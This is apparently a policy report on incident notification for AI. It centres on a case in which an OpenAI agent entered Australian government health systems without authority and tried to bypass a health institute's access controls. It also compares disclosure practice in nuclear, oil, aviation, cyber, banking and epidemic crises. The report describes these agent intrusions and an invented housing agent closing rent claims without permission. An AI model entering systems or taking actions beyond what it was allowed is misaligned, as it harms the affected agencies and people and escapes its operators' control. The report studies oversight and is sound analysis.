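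The comparison is imperfect, though. Marles was mainly worried that the agent had got past a barrier without anyone asking it to, and he said this was the first time an AI agent was known to have entered Australian government systems without authority. Presumably, he would have had the same worry even after a prompt telephone call. The government also had political reasons to emphasise the incident. Albanese announced it before a UN speech in which he called for tighter AI regulation, according to Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public după ce modele sale au spart*.

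After the apology, Albanese's tone quickly changed, and he described OpenAI as constructive and open. It's hard to know how much trust this reflects, because each side had something to gain from the other. OpenAI is helping to build a huge data centre outside Sydney, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* notes, and the government wants AI companies to invest. The public's view is even harder to measure. In an August survey by JWS Research, reported by The Straits Times, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, but they had not yet heard about the portal.

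The lack of quick, frank notice mattered even though nobody lost personal data, because Services Australia didn't know that on 11 September. Its staff knew that something had been inside a government health server in June and that the company responsible thought no patient records were involved. They had to spend days checking for themselves, and the government closed a portal that researchers relied on and moved its data elsewhere. Better notice would have let them plan that work instead of rushing it.

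OpenAI's threshold for telling people is also open to question. It judged that the activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet its criterion for disclosure because the access "seemed consistent with public access". The downloaded material does appear to have been public, but agents had also tried and failed to bypass the institute's access controls. Most organisations would want to know about such an attempt, particularly when it was followed by a successful entry into another government system.

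### What the government did next

The government set up a taskforce to investigate, with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, assisting in the forensic work. It also ordered a rapid review by government agencies, began reviewing the security of its own computer systems and asked whether OpenAI had broken the law. One question for the inquiry is why Australia's security agencies failed to notice the intrusion. OpenAI is separately forming an Australian taskforce, with independent experts, to recommend how developers and governments should coordinate.

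The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee that they would welcome a reporting requirement. Their support commits them to little before the bill is written, but they would benefit from a clear rule because they would not have to guess what each government expects.

If Australia had already required notice within 72 hours of awareness, OpenAI would have had to write by 15 August, 26 days before it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days in which OpenAI hadn't looked, or the government's own fortnight of delay. Its effect would also have depended on what counted as a reportable incident. Under the American states' definition, which refers to deaths, injuries and billion-dollar losses, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report. A duty to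 report unauthorised access would have covered the case without anyone having to prove harm.

The drafters also have to consider companies that don't report incidents. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't sent its email. OpenAI then faced a hearing, an apology tour and an inquiry into possible criminal charges. A cynical executive at another company could conclude that OpenAI shouldn't have sent the email. Ministers directed much of their anger at the delay, which should reassure companies that report quickly. The legislation would reassure them more if it made prompt, honest notice a reason for leniency and failure to report a separate offence.

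### Singapore's request

On 13 October K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could understand them as they happened. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, replied two days later. He promised that OpenAI would contact an affected organisation as soon as it was confident that it had identified an incident, but he gave no deadline and said the company was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

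Lehane's answer sounds like a retreat from what Kwon had said nine days earlier, but the two may be consistent. OpenAI could be confident that something had happened while knowing little about it, and on that reading it should have emailed Australia by 12 August. But "confident" is vague, and a lawyer could argue that it requires most of the investigation that Kwon had said should no longer come first. Shanmugam had asked for immediate notice, and Lehane's answer let OpenAI decide the point from which "immediately" is measured.

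Lehane did not name a figure because governments want different things. Some, he said, want "a really deep analysis" before OpenAI comes to them, and others want to know as soon as the company does. He thought each government should set its own deadline, within common international standards like the existing ones for reporting software vulnerabilities.

He is probably right that governments' preferences differ. A small agency without security staff may find a vague warning useless and alarming, whereas one with a round-the-clock operations centre can start checking its own logs straight away. But this is a weaker argument for waiting than it seems, because a government that wants deep analysis can put a three-line notice aside until the analysis arrives, while one that wanted to know at once can't recover the weeks it spent not knowing. If OpenAI hasn't asked a government which it prefers,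 sending the short notice is safer.

The company could ask governments in the countries where it does business whom to call about an incident and how much to tell them. It has offices and contacts there, and the questions would fit on one page. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction in Singapore, where it opened an office on 14 October and signed an agreement with the government that covers technical exchanges on incident response and testing.

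## Lessons from nuclear, oil and aviation accidents

OpenAI wouldn't give Singapore a deadline, but American nuclear plants have had to meet deadlines of hours for decades. This is largely because of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when the company, its regulator and the state government contradicted one another for five days. The official inquiries into that accident, and into later ones at Fukushima, in the Gulf of Mexico and aboard a Boeing airliner, show what happens when companies and regulators give notice late, avoid using a particular word, publish a number they can't support or speak when they shouldn't.

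### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 04:00 on 28 March 1979, a reactor on Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began to lose cooling, and about half its core melted that morning. The utility, Metropolitan Edison, declared an emergency shortly before 07:00 and telephoned the state within minutes. When it called the regional office of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), it reached an answering service. The service tried two officials at home, but both were on their way to work, so the NRC didn't hear about the accident until the office opened at 07:45. OpenAI's email in 2026 was similarly delayed because it went to a mailbox that staff checked once a day.

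The messages then began to conflict. Just before 11:00 the lieutenant governor, William Scranton, relied on the company's account and told reporters that everything was under control. That afternoon he learned that the plant had been venting steam that might be radioactive. When asked why he hadn't mentioned this to the press, a company vice president replied that it hadn't come up. Cruise's staff offered a similar defence for not mentioning the dragging. At 16:30 Scranton told reporters that the company had given them and the state conflicting information.

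The regulator, the NRC, made the worst mistake two days later. On Friday morning a helicopter measured 1,200 millirem an hour directly above the plant's vent stack. NRC staff near Washington feared a release and had just calculated that it would produce the same figure at ground level. They took the reading as confirmation and advised the state to evacuate. The state's own radiation experts disagreed, but jammed telephone lines slowed their objection, and a county official had already told radio listeners to be ready to leave. The NRC's chairman said he and the governor were "like a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions". At 12:30 the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. About 144,000 people evacuated.

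President Carter's commission, led by John Kemeny, concluded that the main health effect of the Three Mile Island accident was mental stress. The radiation doses were small, so the confused messages may well have done more harm than the radiation itself.

Carter sent a senior NRC engineer, Harold Denton, to the plant on Friday. The company stopped its press briefings the next day and left Denton to explain the reactor's condition. A single informed spokesman calmed people, though that evening Denton had to contradict his own headquarters about whether a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. (It couldn't.)

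The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* recommended dividing responsibility for informing the public by subject. The utility runs the plant, so it should be the main source on the plant's condition, with the NRC providing background and technical briefings. The state decides on evacuation, so one state agency should issue all information about protecting the public. The people who brief reporters must have direct access to those who know the facts. The commission also found that some of the bodies involved had written their emergency plans without coordinating them, and that the plans differed on how to classify an accident and whom to notify.

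This division would suit the housing agency whose AI agent closed rent claims. The developer would say what the agent had done and whether it was still running, and the agency would tell tenants whether to expect their money. Each would need to know what the other was about to say, but wouldn't have to approve every sentence.

### The American nuclear notification rule

After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had dedicated telephone lines installed in the control rooms of all operating plants. Lifting the receiver automatically rings the NRC's operations centre, and the two sides can keep the line open as long as they need it. The NRC also told plants to call within an hour of losing control of a reactor or finding it in an unexpected condition.

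The current rule, section 50.72 of the federal nuclear regulations, dates from 1983 and has been amended many times. eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* gives the text as of July 2026.

| First notice due | Deadline runs from | Main events covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Declaring an emergency | Any of the emergency classes in the plant's plan; the plant calls state or local agencies first |
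| 1 hour | Occurrence | A permitted departure from the plant's technical operating limits |
| 4 hours | Occurrence | A shutdown that the operating limits require; emergency cooling; an unplanned trip of a running reactor; a health, safety or environmental event for which the company plans a news release or notifies another agency |
| 8 hours | Occurrence | Serious damage to safety barriers; a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working; taking a contaminated person to hospital; a major loss of communications |

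In every row the plant must call "as soon as practical" or immediately, and the hours are only an outer limit. Most deadlines run from the event itself, so a plant can't gain time by putting off a finding. It must also report events it discovers late, up to three years after they occurred. The emergency deadline starts when the plant declares an emergency, so a plant might gain time by declaring late. However, other NRC rules expect a plant to be able to assess and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of seeing the signs, and to alert the state within another 15.

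The events that a nuclear plant must report within eight hours include near misses. For example, a plant must report a fault that could have prevented a safety system from shutting down the reactor, even if nobody needed the system that day. California, New York and Illinois in most cases require AI developers to report an incident only after it causes death, injury or enormous damage.

The duties that follow the first call are the most worth copying. During the event, the plant must immediately report any worsening, the results of its assessments, whether its protective measures are working, and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". If the NRC asks, the plant must keep a line open continuously. In more serious emergencies, it must also start sending plant data automatically within an hour of declaring the emergency.

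Under a comparable rule, Cruise would have had to call both regulators immediately at 12:40 on 3 October 2023, when engineers showed senior leaders a chart of the car's second movement. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have had to correct its statement about credentials as soon as it knew it was wrong. The European code's four-weekly updates are far slower, and the American state laws don't require any updates.

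The news-release clause nearly bans surprise announcements, but it gives the plant up to four hours after the event to call the NRC and doesn't require the call to come before the press release. A company could publish in the first hour and call in the third. An AI rule could easily close this gap by requiring the call first.

The industry has long argued that parts of the list are excessive. In 2000 the NRC stopped requiring some reports about events of little safety significance, but kept those it might need to act on or to answer public concern (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations*, 2000). The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, petitioned in 2018 to remove all the non-emergency notices (Nuclear News, *NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements*, 2021).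 Industry commenters told the NRC that they learned about other plants' problems mainly from later written reports and inspection findings, and that losing the calls would not matter to them (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2021).

That is good evidence about how companies learn from one another, but weaker evidence about what a regulator needs during an incident. A written report that arrives weeks later can't help an official decide whether to send someone to the site. Still, the NRC took the complaint seriously and in 2021 started work on eliminating some of the notices. In September 2026 it proposed updating the non-emergency requirements as part of a broad overhaul of reactor regulation (Hale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The final version is due on 31 March 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*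 (2026).

The follow-up duties have attracted less opposition. A separate final rule for new kinds of reactor, which the NRC published in March 2026, repeats them almost word for word, including the open line. It narrows one slightly by requiring only "important" information about behaviour that the operators don't understand. People who want to copy the nuclear system for AI should probably start with these duties and be more selective about which triggers to adopt.

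### Fukushima, 2011

The operator at Fukushima gave the authorities an early damage estimate but misled the public about what it meant. An earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on 11 March 2011, and three reactors melted down. On 14 March the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) told the authorities that a computer simulation showed damage to between 25 and 55 percent of the fuel. *TEPCO head blamed for late mention of ‘meltdown’* reports that the company's manual defined a meltdown as damage above 5 percent. TEPCO publicly described the damage as "core damage" until May, when another simulation showed that the fuel in one reactor had almost entirely melted.

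The manual came to light only in February 2016. Nuclear Engineering International reported that staff who followed it could have identified a meltdown within three days. TEPCO then commissioned three lawyers to find out why nobody had. They reported in June 2016 that the company's president in 2011, Masataka Shimizu, had told staff not to use the word "meltdown". A public relations official had passed his instruction to a vice president during a press conference.

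It took longer to establish whether Shimizu had been following orders. The Japan Times (2016) reported that the lawyers thought it highly likely that the government had pressured him. Yukio Edano, the government's chief spokesman during the crisis, denied it, and South China Morning Post's *Former Japanese official denies pressuring power company* notes that the lawyers had no direct evidence. In December 2017 a joint committee of TEPCO and Niigata prefecture, where the company has another nuclear plant, concluded that the prime minister's office had given no instruction about the word "meltdown". Shimizu told the committee that he had acted on his own. He thought that the term had no clear definition and that announcing a meltdown might cause panic unless the company had first reached a consensus with the prime minister's office.

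The later finding deserves more weight because the committee had Shimizu's own explanation, whereas the lawyers had inferred an order from what he could still remember. The lawyer who led the 2016 inquiry admitted that he had limited powers and little time. He and a colleague had also worked on an earlier inquiry that critics accused of favouring TEPCO, according to *DPJ leaders deny urging cover-up of Fukushima meltdown*. The company's in-house investigators had known about the instruction but left it out of their 2012 report, apparently because they thought it unimportant.

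Even if no official banned the word "meltdown", the government may have contributed to TEPCO's silence. On 12 March TEPCO released a photograph of a wrecked reactor building without telling the government first, which displeased someone there. The next day the prime minister and Edano met TEPCO's president, Shimizu, and gave him instructions about sharing information. On 14 March Shimizu banned the word. A company that has just been in trouble for surprising ministers may decide that it needs their agreement before saying anything alarming. Any arrangement meant to prevent surprise announcements carries this risk. A regulator can reduce it by asking for advance notice of a statement, with a short fixed delay at most, and by saying plainly that it isn't asking to approve the contents.

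The lawyers who reported in 2016 found that TEPCO broke no law by avoiding the word "meltdown", so any harm to the company was mostly lost trust. Five years after the accident, its new president, Naomi Hirose, told a news conference "I would say it was a coverup", as quoted in the Toronto Star's *Japanese utility admits to ‘coverup’ during Fukushima nuclear meltdown* (2016). Niigata refused to discuss restarting TEPCO's plant there until the joint inquiry had finished. The plant didn't restart a reactor until January 2026, although security lapses there and wider opposition to nuclear power explain much of that delay. The effects of avoiding the word can't be separated from those of the three meltdowns.

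The case also shows the danger of mild labels. Officials who received the figure of 25 to 55 percent had the information they needed, but the public had only a mild phrase. OpenAI gave the authorities a similarly mild label when its email to Services Australia described an intrusion as a vulnerability.

### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and BP's well leaked oil from the seabed until 15 July. BP and the US government published estimates of the leak from the start, but these were far too low. *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, a staff working paper from the national commission on the spill, traces the official estimates.

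| Date, 2010 | Official estimate, barrels a day | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | No apparent leak | Coast Guard |
| 24 April | 1,000 | Unclear; apparently BP, without a stated method |
| 28 April | 5,000 | A rough estimate by a government scientist |
| 27 May | 12,000 to 19,000 | A new government panel of flow experts |
| 10 June | 20,000 to 40,000 | The same panel |
| 15 June | 35,000 to 60,000 | Government scientists, with better data from the well |
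| 2 August | 62,000 at first, falling to 53,000 | Final government estimate: 4.9 million barrels in all |

The estimate of 5,000 barrels a day went unrevised for 29 days, and the final estimate for the start of the leak was about twelve times as high. Outside scientists had produced higher estimates early, including one from the first days of May, based on satellite images, of more than 26,000 barrels a day. Another, based on a video of the leak that BP released in mid-May, was around 70,000. BP maintained that nobody could measure the flow reliably. If so, that was a reason to publish a wide range instead of a single figure.

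The low estimates hurt the government because the Coast Guard had announced them to the public through its joint command with BP. When a company and its regulator share a figure and it is wrong, nobody with authority is left to correct it. The commission's staff concluded that the low estimates made the government look either not fully competent or not fully candid. The staff also reported being told that the White House budget office had refused a request from government scientists to publish their worst-case models. Releasing those models would have frightened people, but probably less than watching the official number rise five times in two months.

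It is less certain that the low figures slowed the response. Officials said they had prepared from the beginning for a much larger spill than the figures they gave the press suggested. The commission's staff accepted that this was mostly true of the response at the surface, but thought the low figures might have hindered the work on the seabed. In late May BP tried to stop the well by pumping heavy mud into it, an operation called a top kill. Prosecutors later said that BP's engineers had thought it unlikely to work if the flow exceeded 15,000 barrels a day. The official estimate was 5,000 when BP began the attempt, which failed.

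BP had higher estimates of its own. In November 2012 it agreed to plead guilty to obstructing Congress by understating the flow, and to pay $525 million to settle a securities regulator's claim that it had misled investors with the figure of 5,000 barrels a day. The regulator said BP had internal data pointing to possible flows as high as 146,000, so the company's private estimates could have been far too high or far too low. A jury later acquitted the executive whom prosecutors blamed for the false statements. BP also had a reason to prefer a low number, because federal law sets pollution fines by the barrel.

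The final government figure may have been too high. In 2015 a federal judge settled on 4 million barrels released, almost a fifth less than the government's 4.9 million. But the government had given a 10 percent margin with its August estimate, and this revision did far less damage than the early ones. Saying "between 1,000 and 60,000, and we are trying to narrow it down" in April would probably have served both sides better. Experiments on how people react to stated uncertainty are better evidence on this than one oil spill, though.

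An AI developer faces the same temptation to give a firm number too early when officials ask how many systems an agent has entered. On the first day, the honest answer may be "at least four, and we have searched a tenth of the logs". If the developer just says "four" and later finds more, it will look as if it understated the number at first.

### Boeing and the air accident investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, is independent of the aviation regulator and can't order anyone to ground an aircraft. It can't employ experts on every aircraft part, so it admits manufacturers, airlines and unions to an investigation as *parties*. Their engineers work alongside the investigators and see much of the evidence as it comes in. Lawyers and insurers can't take part. In exchange for this access, a party agrees not to release investigative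 information before the NTSB does, though it may pass facts to its own staff if they need them to prevent another accident.

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. A month later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a preliminary report indicating that four bolts were missing when the aircraft left the factory. At a factory briefing on 25 June, a Boeing executive discussed the case with journalists, including how the missing bolts related to missing paperwork. Two days later, the NTSB said Boeing had "blatantly violated" its agreement with the agency by giving the press non-public information and speculating about causes.

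Boeing stayed in the investigation but lost access to the information investigators produced, and it couldn't question witnesses at a hearing that August. The NTSB also said it would give details of the breach to the Justice Department's fraud section, which was already looking into Boeing. The company apologised and said it had meant to make clear that it accepted responsibility.

The NTSB objected that Boeing had portrayed the investigation as a search for the person who did the work on the panel, when investigators were studying how the mistake could happen at the factory. The punishment can look severe for comments that put no passenger at risk, but a company that speaks first can determine what the public thinks an investigation is about. Tesla did something similar in 2018, after a fatal crash of a car using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. While still a party to the investigation,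 it published details suggesting that the driver had ignored warnings. The NTSB removed Tesla from the investigation, and Tesla replied that the public had a right to the information.

Tesla's objection has some merit, because these investigations usually take a year or more. If a rule of silence prevented all public warnings until the final report, people would die. American aviation authorities issue warnings before they can explain an accident. The regulator grounded 171 aircraft the day after the Portland accident, a month before anyone published the finding about the bolts. Airlines could inspect the other panels without knowing why that one had come off. The NTSB also gives public briefings from the scene and can issue urgent safety recommendations at any point.

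The system for warnings can still fail when a prompt warning leaves out something pilots would want to know. After a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin within about a week, telling pilots how to respond to a faulty sensor. The bulletin, which regulators accepted, didn't name the flight-control software that had pushed the aircraft's nose down. Investigators hadn't forced Boeing to leave this out. A second crash, in Ethiopia the following March, killed 157 people, and the United States grounded the aircraft three days later.

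It seems worthwhile for developers and regulators to give a single account of an incident's causes, as long as agreeing on it never delays a message that someone could act on. In the Medicare case, OpenAI and the Australian government could have agreed not to discuss why the agent behaved as it did until they had finished investigating. That agreement should not have delayed a warning to replace credentials, even by an hour.

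### What transfers to AI

Some of these practices don't depend on the technology involved. An AI developer can keep a staffed line open to a regulator during an incident, report behaviour it doesn't understand, give a range when it lacks a number, and say what it will announce and when. All of these cost little compared with what OpenAI was spending each day on its review.

The nuclear list of triggers would work less well for AI. Engineers have spent decades working out how a reactor can fail, so the NRC can name the cooling systems whose activation must be reported by telephone. Nobody could have foreseen the need for a rule about posts on a dormant German wiki. Rules for AI would have to name broader kinds of event, such as an agent entering an outside system without permission, and rely more on the duty to report what the developer can't explain. That duty would need a threshold of seriousness,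 because AI models do puzzling things far more often than reactors do.

Nuclear plants also have fixed locations, so each operator knows which state and county to call, and the NRC oversees fewer than a hundred power reactors. OpenAI's agents had touched more than 100 organisations by early October 2026, in places the company hadn't predicted. A developer can arrange contacts with major regulators beforehand, but it will often have to find the affected agency's number during the incident.

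The regulator's knowledge of the site is the hardest thing for AI regulators to reproduce. The NRC stations resident inspectors at power plants, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires operators to give them office space and immediate access. When a plant telephones the operations centre, the NRC can ask someone who already knows the control room to go and look. AI regulators have no comparable staff inside developers, so they depend almost entirely on the developers' accounts. Live data could fill part of the gap, as the automatic feed from reactors does. But an agent's logs, unlike reactor temperatures, may contain customers' files or a working method for breaking into a server, so a developer would have good reason to filter them before sending.

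As in the Cruise case, licences give companies a reason to be open with regulators. A nuclear operator that hides a fault can lose permission to run its plant, and Boeing needs government approval for its aircraft. Both will also deal with the same officials for decades. AI developers mostly don't need licences, so a reporting deadline copied from these industries would probably need its own penalty.

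## Lessons from cyberattacks, bank runs and epidemics

Unlike most nuclear and aviation accidents, a cyberattack, bank run or epidemic can keep spreading while officials discuss it, and what they tell people can speed it up or slow it down. A warning about a software flaw helps owners fix it but also shows criminals where to look. News that a bank needs help can prompt savers to withdraw their money, which makes the bank's problem worse. Rules in these fields therefore cover the first call about an incident and also who else should be told, and when.

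### Staged reporting of cyberattacks

The European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022 covers organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. If an incident seriously disrupts their services or harms other people, or could do so, they must report it in stages to a national computer security incident response team or another authority.

| Stage | Due | Required contents |
|---|---|---|
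| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | Whether the organisation suspects a malicious or unlawful act; whether other countries could feel the effects |
| Incident notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | Corrections to the early warning; a first assessment of severity and impact; technical signs of the intrusion, if available |
| Intermediate report | When the authority asks | Current status |
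| Final report | One month after the incident notification | Full description, likely cause, remedies and cross-border effects |

If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the organisation sends a progress report instead and finishes the final one within a month of dealing with the incident.

The early warning's main virtue is that it requires very little information. The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110* says that reporting shouldn't take staff away from handling the incident. *Harmonised notification process*, from Luxembourg's regulator ILR, says that companies can send the warning before they know the impact, even if the incident may turn out not to be significant. The European code for AI models also allows gaps in a first report, but its form still has spaces for the chain of events and the evidence of the model's involvement. An engineer who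 has to leave most of a form blank may prefer to wait until they know more.

Unlike the American AI laws, NIS2 also places duties on the authority. Where possible, the response team must answer within 24 hours with initial feedback and, if the organisation wants it, advice on limiting the damage. The team must be reachable at all times by several means and must publicise how to contact it. These arrangements would also suit an AI developer that needed to report a stray agent. Under the directive, notifying can't in itself increase an organisation's liability.

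NIS2 requires the organisation whose services suffer to report an incident. If an OpenAI agent had entered a Medicare portal in an EU country, the agency running the portal might have had to report the intrusion, but it knew nothing about it. OpenAI did know, but would have had to report only if the incident had seriously affected its own services or customers. Since 11 September 2026, a newer EU law on the security of digital products has required manufacturers to send a warning within 24 hours and a notice within 72 hours about severe incidents affecting the security of their products, according to a table by the law firm Taylor Wessing. That law deals mainly with products that attackers exploit, and it is less clear that it covers a product that carries out an attack.

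There is little public evidence on whether authorities use staged notices or leave them unread. National contact points must send anonymised totals to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, every three months. These totals can show how many notices arrived, but not what anyone did after reading them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies file reports under several EU laws through one portal, which suggests that duplicate reports had become a burden, at least for the senders. The duty to reply is probably the best protection against unread warnings, because a company that hears nothing for two days knows to call.

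### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

In *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, someone who finds a flaw in a computer system tells its owner privately, gives the owner time to fix it, and publishes the details on an agreed date. Finders often set a default deadline in case the owner does nothing. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

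Under NIS2, each EU country must appoint a response team to act as a go-between for people who find security flaws and the owners of the affected systems. The team identifies and contacts the owner, helps the finder, who can stay anonymous, and negotiates when to make the flaw public. It also manages flaws that affect several organisations. In autumn 2026, a similar go-between could have found the right contact at each of the organisations OpenAI was notifying one by one.

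The agreed delay applies only to publication. A finder tells the owner straight away, so the practice does not justify a developer spending 29 days checking its facts before writing to anyone. The practice is also meant for finders who have done nothing wrong. A developer whose agent has broken into a server is in a poor position to give the owner a deadline, and the owner may want to involve the police before anything becomes public.

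In 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which, within a week of reporting a flaw, it names the affected product and the date the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. AI developers could similarly tell the public that an agent entered a government system, and when to expect a fuller account, without revealing how the agent got in.

### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a British mortgage lender that raised most of its money in financial markets rather than from savers. Those markets seized up in August 2007, and within weeks it needed emergency support from the Bank of England. Milne and Wood (2008), in *Shattered on the Rock?*, reconstruct what happened next from evidence officials and directors gave Parliament's Treasury Committee.

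| September 2007 | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 10 | A deputy governor of the Bank of England first discusses the support with Northern Rock's chief executive |
| Tuesday 11 | Officials conclude that they can't keep the support secret; the plan is to announce it on Monday 17 |
| Thursday 13, afternoon | Rumours start in the market; at 16:00 officials move the announcement to Friday morning |
| Thursday 13, 20:30 | The BBC reports that Northern Rock has asked for emergency support |
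| Friday 14 | Officials announce the support at 07:00; savers queue outside branches |
| Sunday 16 | The Chancellor, Alistair Darling, decides to guarantee the bank's deposits |
| Monday 17, after 17:00 | Darling announces the guarantee, and the run stops |

Northern Rock had wanted to wait until Monday, partly to expand its website's capacity over the weekend. The website collapsed on Friday and the telephone lines were reportedly jammed, according to the Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report*. The bank had only 72 branches, many with a couple of counters, and a large withdrawal could take 15 minutes. A modest number of worried customers was therefore enough to form a queue down the street, and pictures of the queues did more harm. The National Audit Office (2009) puts withdrawals at just over £4.6 billion in a few days, about a fifth of the savings the bank held at the end of 2006.

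The bank's chairman and chief executive both blamed the leak. They had a reason to shift the blame, since the Treasury Committee held the directors mainly responsible for the bank's difficulties. Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, thought the news itself was alarming. Savers who had never thought about how their bank raised money suddenly learned that it needed rescuing. They would have learned the same from a well-organised announcement on Monday, so it is hard to say how much of the run the leak caused.

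Friday's official statement said that the regulator judged Northern Rock to be solvent, with a good loan book, but savers wanted to know whether their money was safe. It wasn't entirely safe, because the national insurance scheme didn't fully cover deposits above £2,000. Monday's guarantee assured them that it was, and the run ended. The guarantee also committed public money, so better wording alone might not have worked on Friday.

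The deputy governor, Sir John Gieve, told the Treasury Committee that officials knew announcing the support would both reassure people and signal that the bank was in trouble. But they hadn't agreed the terms of a guarantee in case the announcement caused more alarm than reassurance. King thought it would have been irresponsible to announce a guarantee on Friday, because people would have asked why it was necessary. That may be right, but officials could have drafted one on Tuesday and held it ready without announcing it. The committee concluded that the authorities should have announced the support within hours of deciding on it, and that their lack of a communications strategy contributed to the run.

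If an AI developer and a regulator agree to keep something about an incident quiet, they should immediately write the statement they will use if it leaks. Agreeing on a statement on the first day would have eased Australian officials' worry that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they did.

### Keeping bank support secret

A year after Northern Rock, the Bank of England lent to two much larger banks, HBOS and Royal Bank of Scotland, without telling the public. Plenderleith (2012), in *Review of the Bank of England's Provision of Emergency Liquidity Assistance*, gives the peak as £61.5 billion. The lending began on 1 October 2008. The Bank disclosed it on 24 November 2009, ten months after the last repayment, and financial markets hardly reacted.

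Plenderleith, a former executive director of the Bank, judged that secrecy had been right, but he also showed how much it depended on circumstances. The loans resembled those in a public scheme that many banks were using, and the wider panic hid any change in the two banks' behaviour. In UK Parliament's *Chancellor makes statement on emergency bank loans* (2009), Darling relayed the Bank's general argument that confidence lasts best if the public hears about support only after conditions have improved.

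Secrecy kept the information from people who might have acted on it. Some members of the Bank's own interest-rate committee didn't know about the loans, and neither did Lloyds TSB's shareholders when they voted in November 2008 to take over HBOS. In 2019 a High Court judge found that the directors should have told the shareholders, although he rejected their claim for damages. The Treasury also broke its own guidelines by not telling two parliamentary committees about the guarantee it had given the Bank, according to UK Parliament's *Treasury breached own guidelines on bank guarantee MPs say* (2010). Since then, chancellors have promised to brief the heads of both committees when they give such a guarantee, and to review every three months whether to tell the public.

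European law now sets conditions for this kind of silence. *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) lets a bank delay announcing that it needs central bank help only if disclosure would threaten both its stability and the financial system's, delay is in the public interest, the bank can keep the information secret, and its regulator consents. The regulator must check at least weekly that the reasons still hold. ESMA (2018), the EU's securities regulator, expects the bank to estimate how long the delay will last and to report anything that changes the estimate. If an accurate rumour about the information spreads, the bank must disclose it as soon as possible.

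Under these rules, the regulator must know the information before it can consent to keeping it from the public. They are therefore not a precedent for a developer to withhold information from the government because of the danger of panic. The conditions would adapt fairly well to an AI incident in which publication would be dangerous. The developer would tell the regulator at once, they would agree on a reason for silence and a date for reviewing it, and both would have a statement ready for a leak.

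### SARS and the International Health Regulations

SARS, a severe respiratory disease that eventually killed almost 800 people worldwide, appeared in southern China in November 2002. China didn't officially report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003. International rules at the time required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China wasn't required to report SARS.

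WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), in force since 2007, added a general test. A government asks whether an event has a serious effect on public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread across borders, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, it must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment and describe any measures it has taken. It must then keep sending timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed information, including laboratory results where possible, but the Regulations set no fixed interval for these updates. Because a government could delay notification by putting off the assessment, countries are also expected to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours.

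A test like this would be quick to use in an AI incident. In the invented housing case, the engineer could say at 11:00 that closing rent claims without permission was unexpected and that forty other cities ran the same update. Those two yes answers would require the developer to call the regulator, even if it hadn't found the cause and no family had yet missed a payment.

Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, call the amendments that countries adopted in June 2024 the most significant since the Regulations replaced the older rules. The amendments kept the 24-hour deadline, as the copy published by the Council of the European Union shows. According to WHO (2024), they were due to take effect for the last group of countries on 19 September 2026.

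Each country has a contact point for these messages. Britain's can take calls at any hour, and UKHSA's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* encourages discussion with WHO about events that fall below the legal threshold. AI regulators would benefit from encouraging similar discussions, since many of the calls they most need to receive will concern behaviour that nobody can yet classify.

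WHO also offers some evidence on whether an authority can cope with large numbers of warnings. It can ask a country about reports from other sources without waiting for the government to come forward. In an average month, staff at PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, scan about 60,000 pieces of information, find about 1,000 relevant signals, pass 40 to the emergency programme and carry out five rapid risk assessments (PAHO, 2023). Countries reported nearly 5,000 events between 2007 and 2022, and WHO declared seven international emergencies, or about one for every 700 reports. The other reports can still be useful, because a country can contain an outbreak that never becomes an emergency. The figures suggest that sorting warnings takes trained staff, and a state office that handles AI reports alongside wildfires and floods may not have enough of them.

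### The first weeks of COVID-19

In a May 2021 report, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its members' request, examined how these rules worked at the start of COVID-19. Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals urgent notices about unexplained pneumonia on 30 December 2019. WHO learned of the cases the next day from public sources. It asked China for information on 1 January and received details of 44 patients on 3 January, although the Regulations call for an initial reply within 24 hours.

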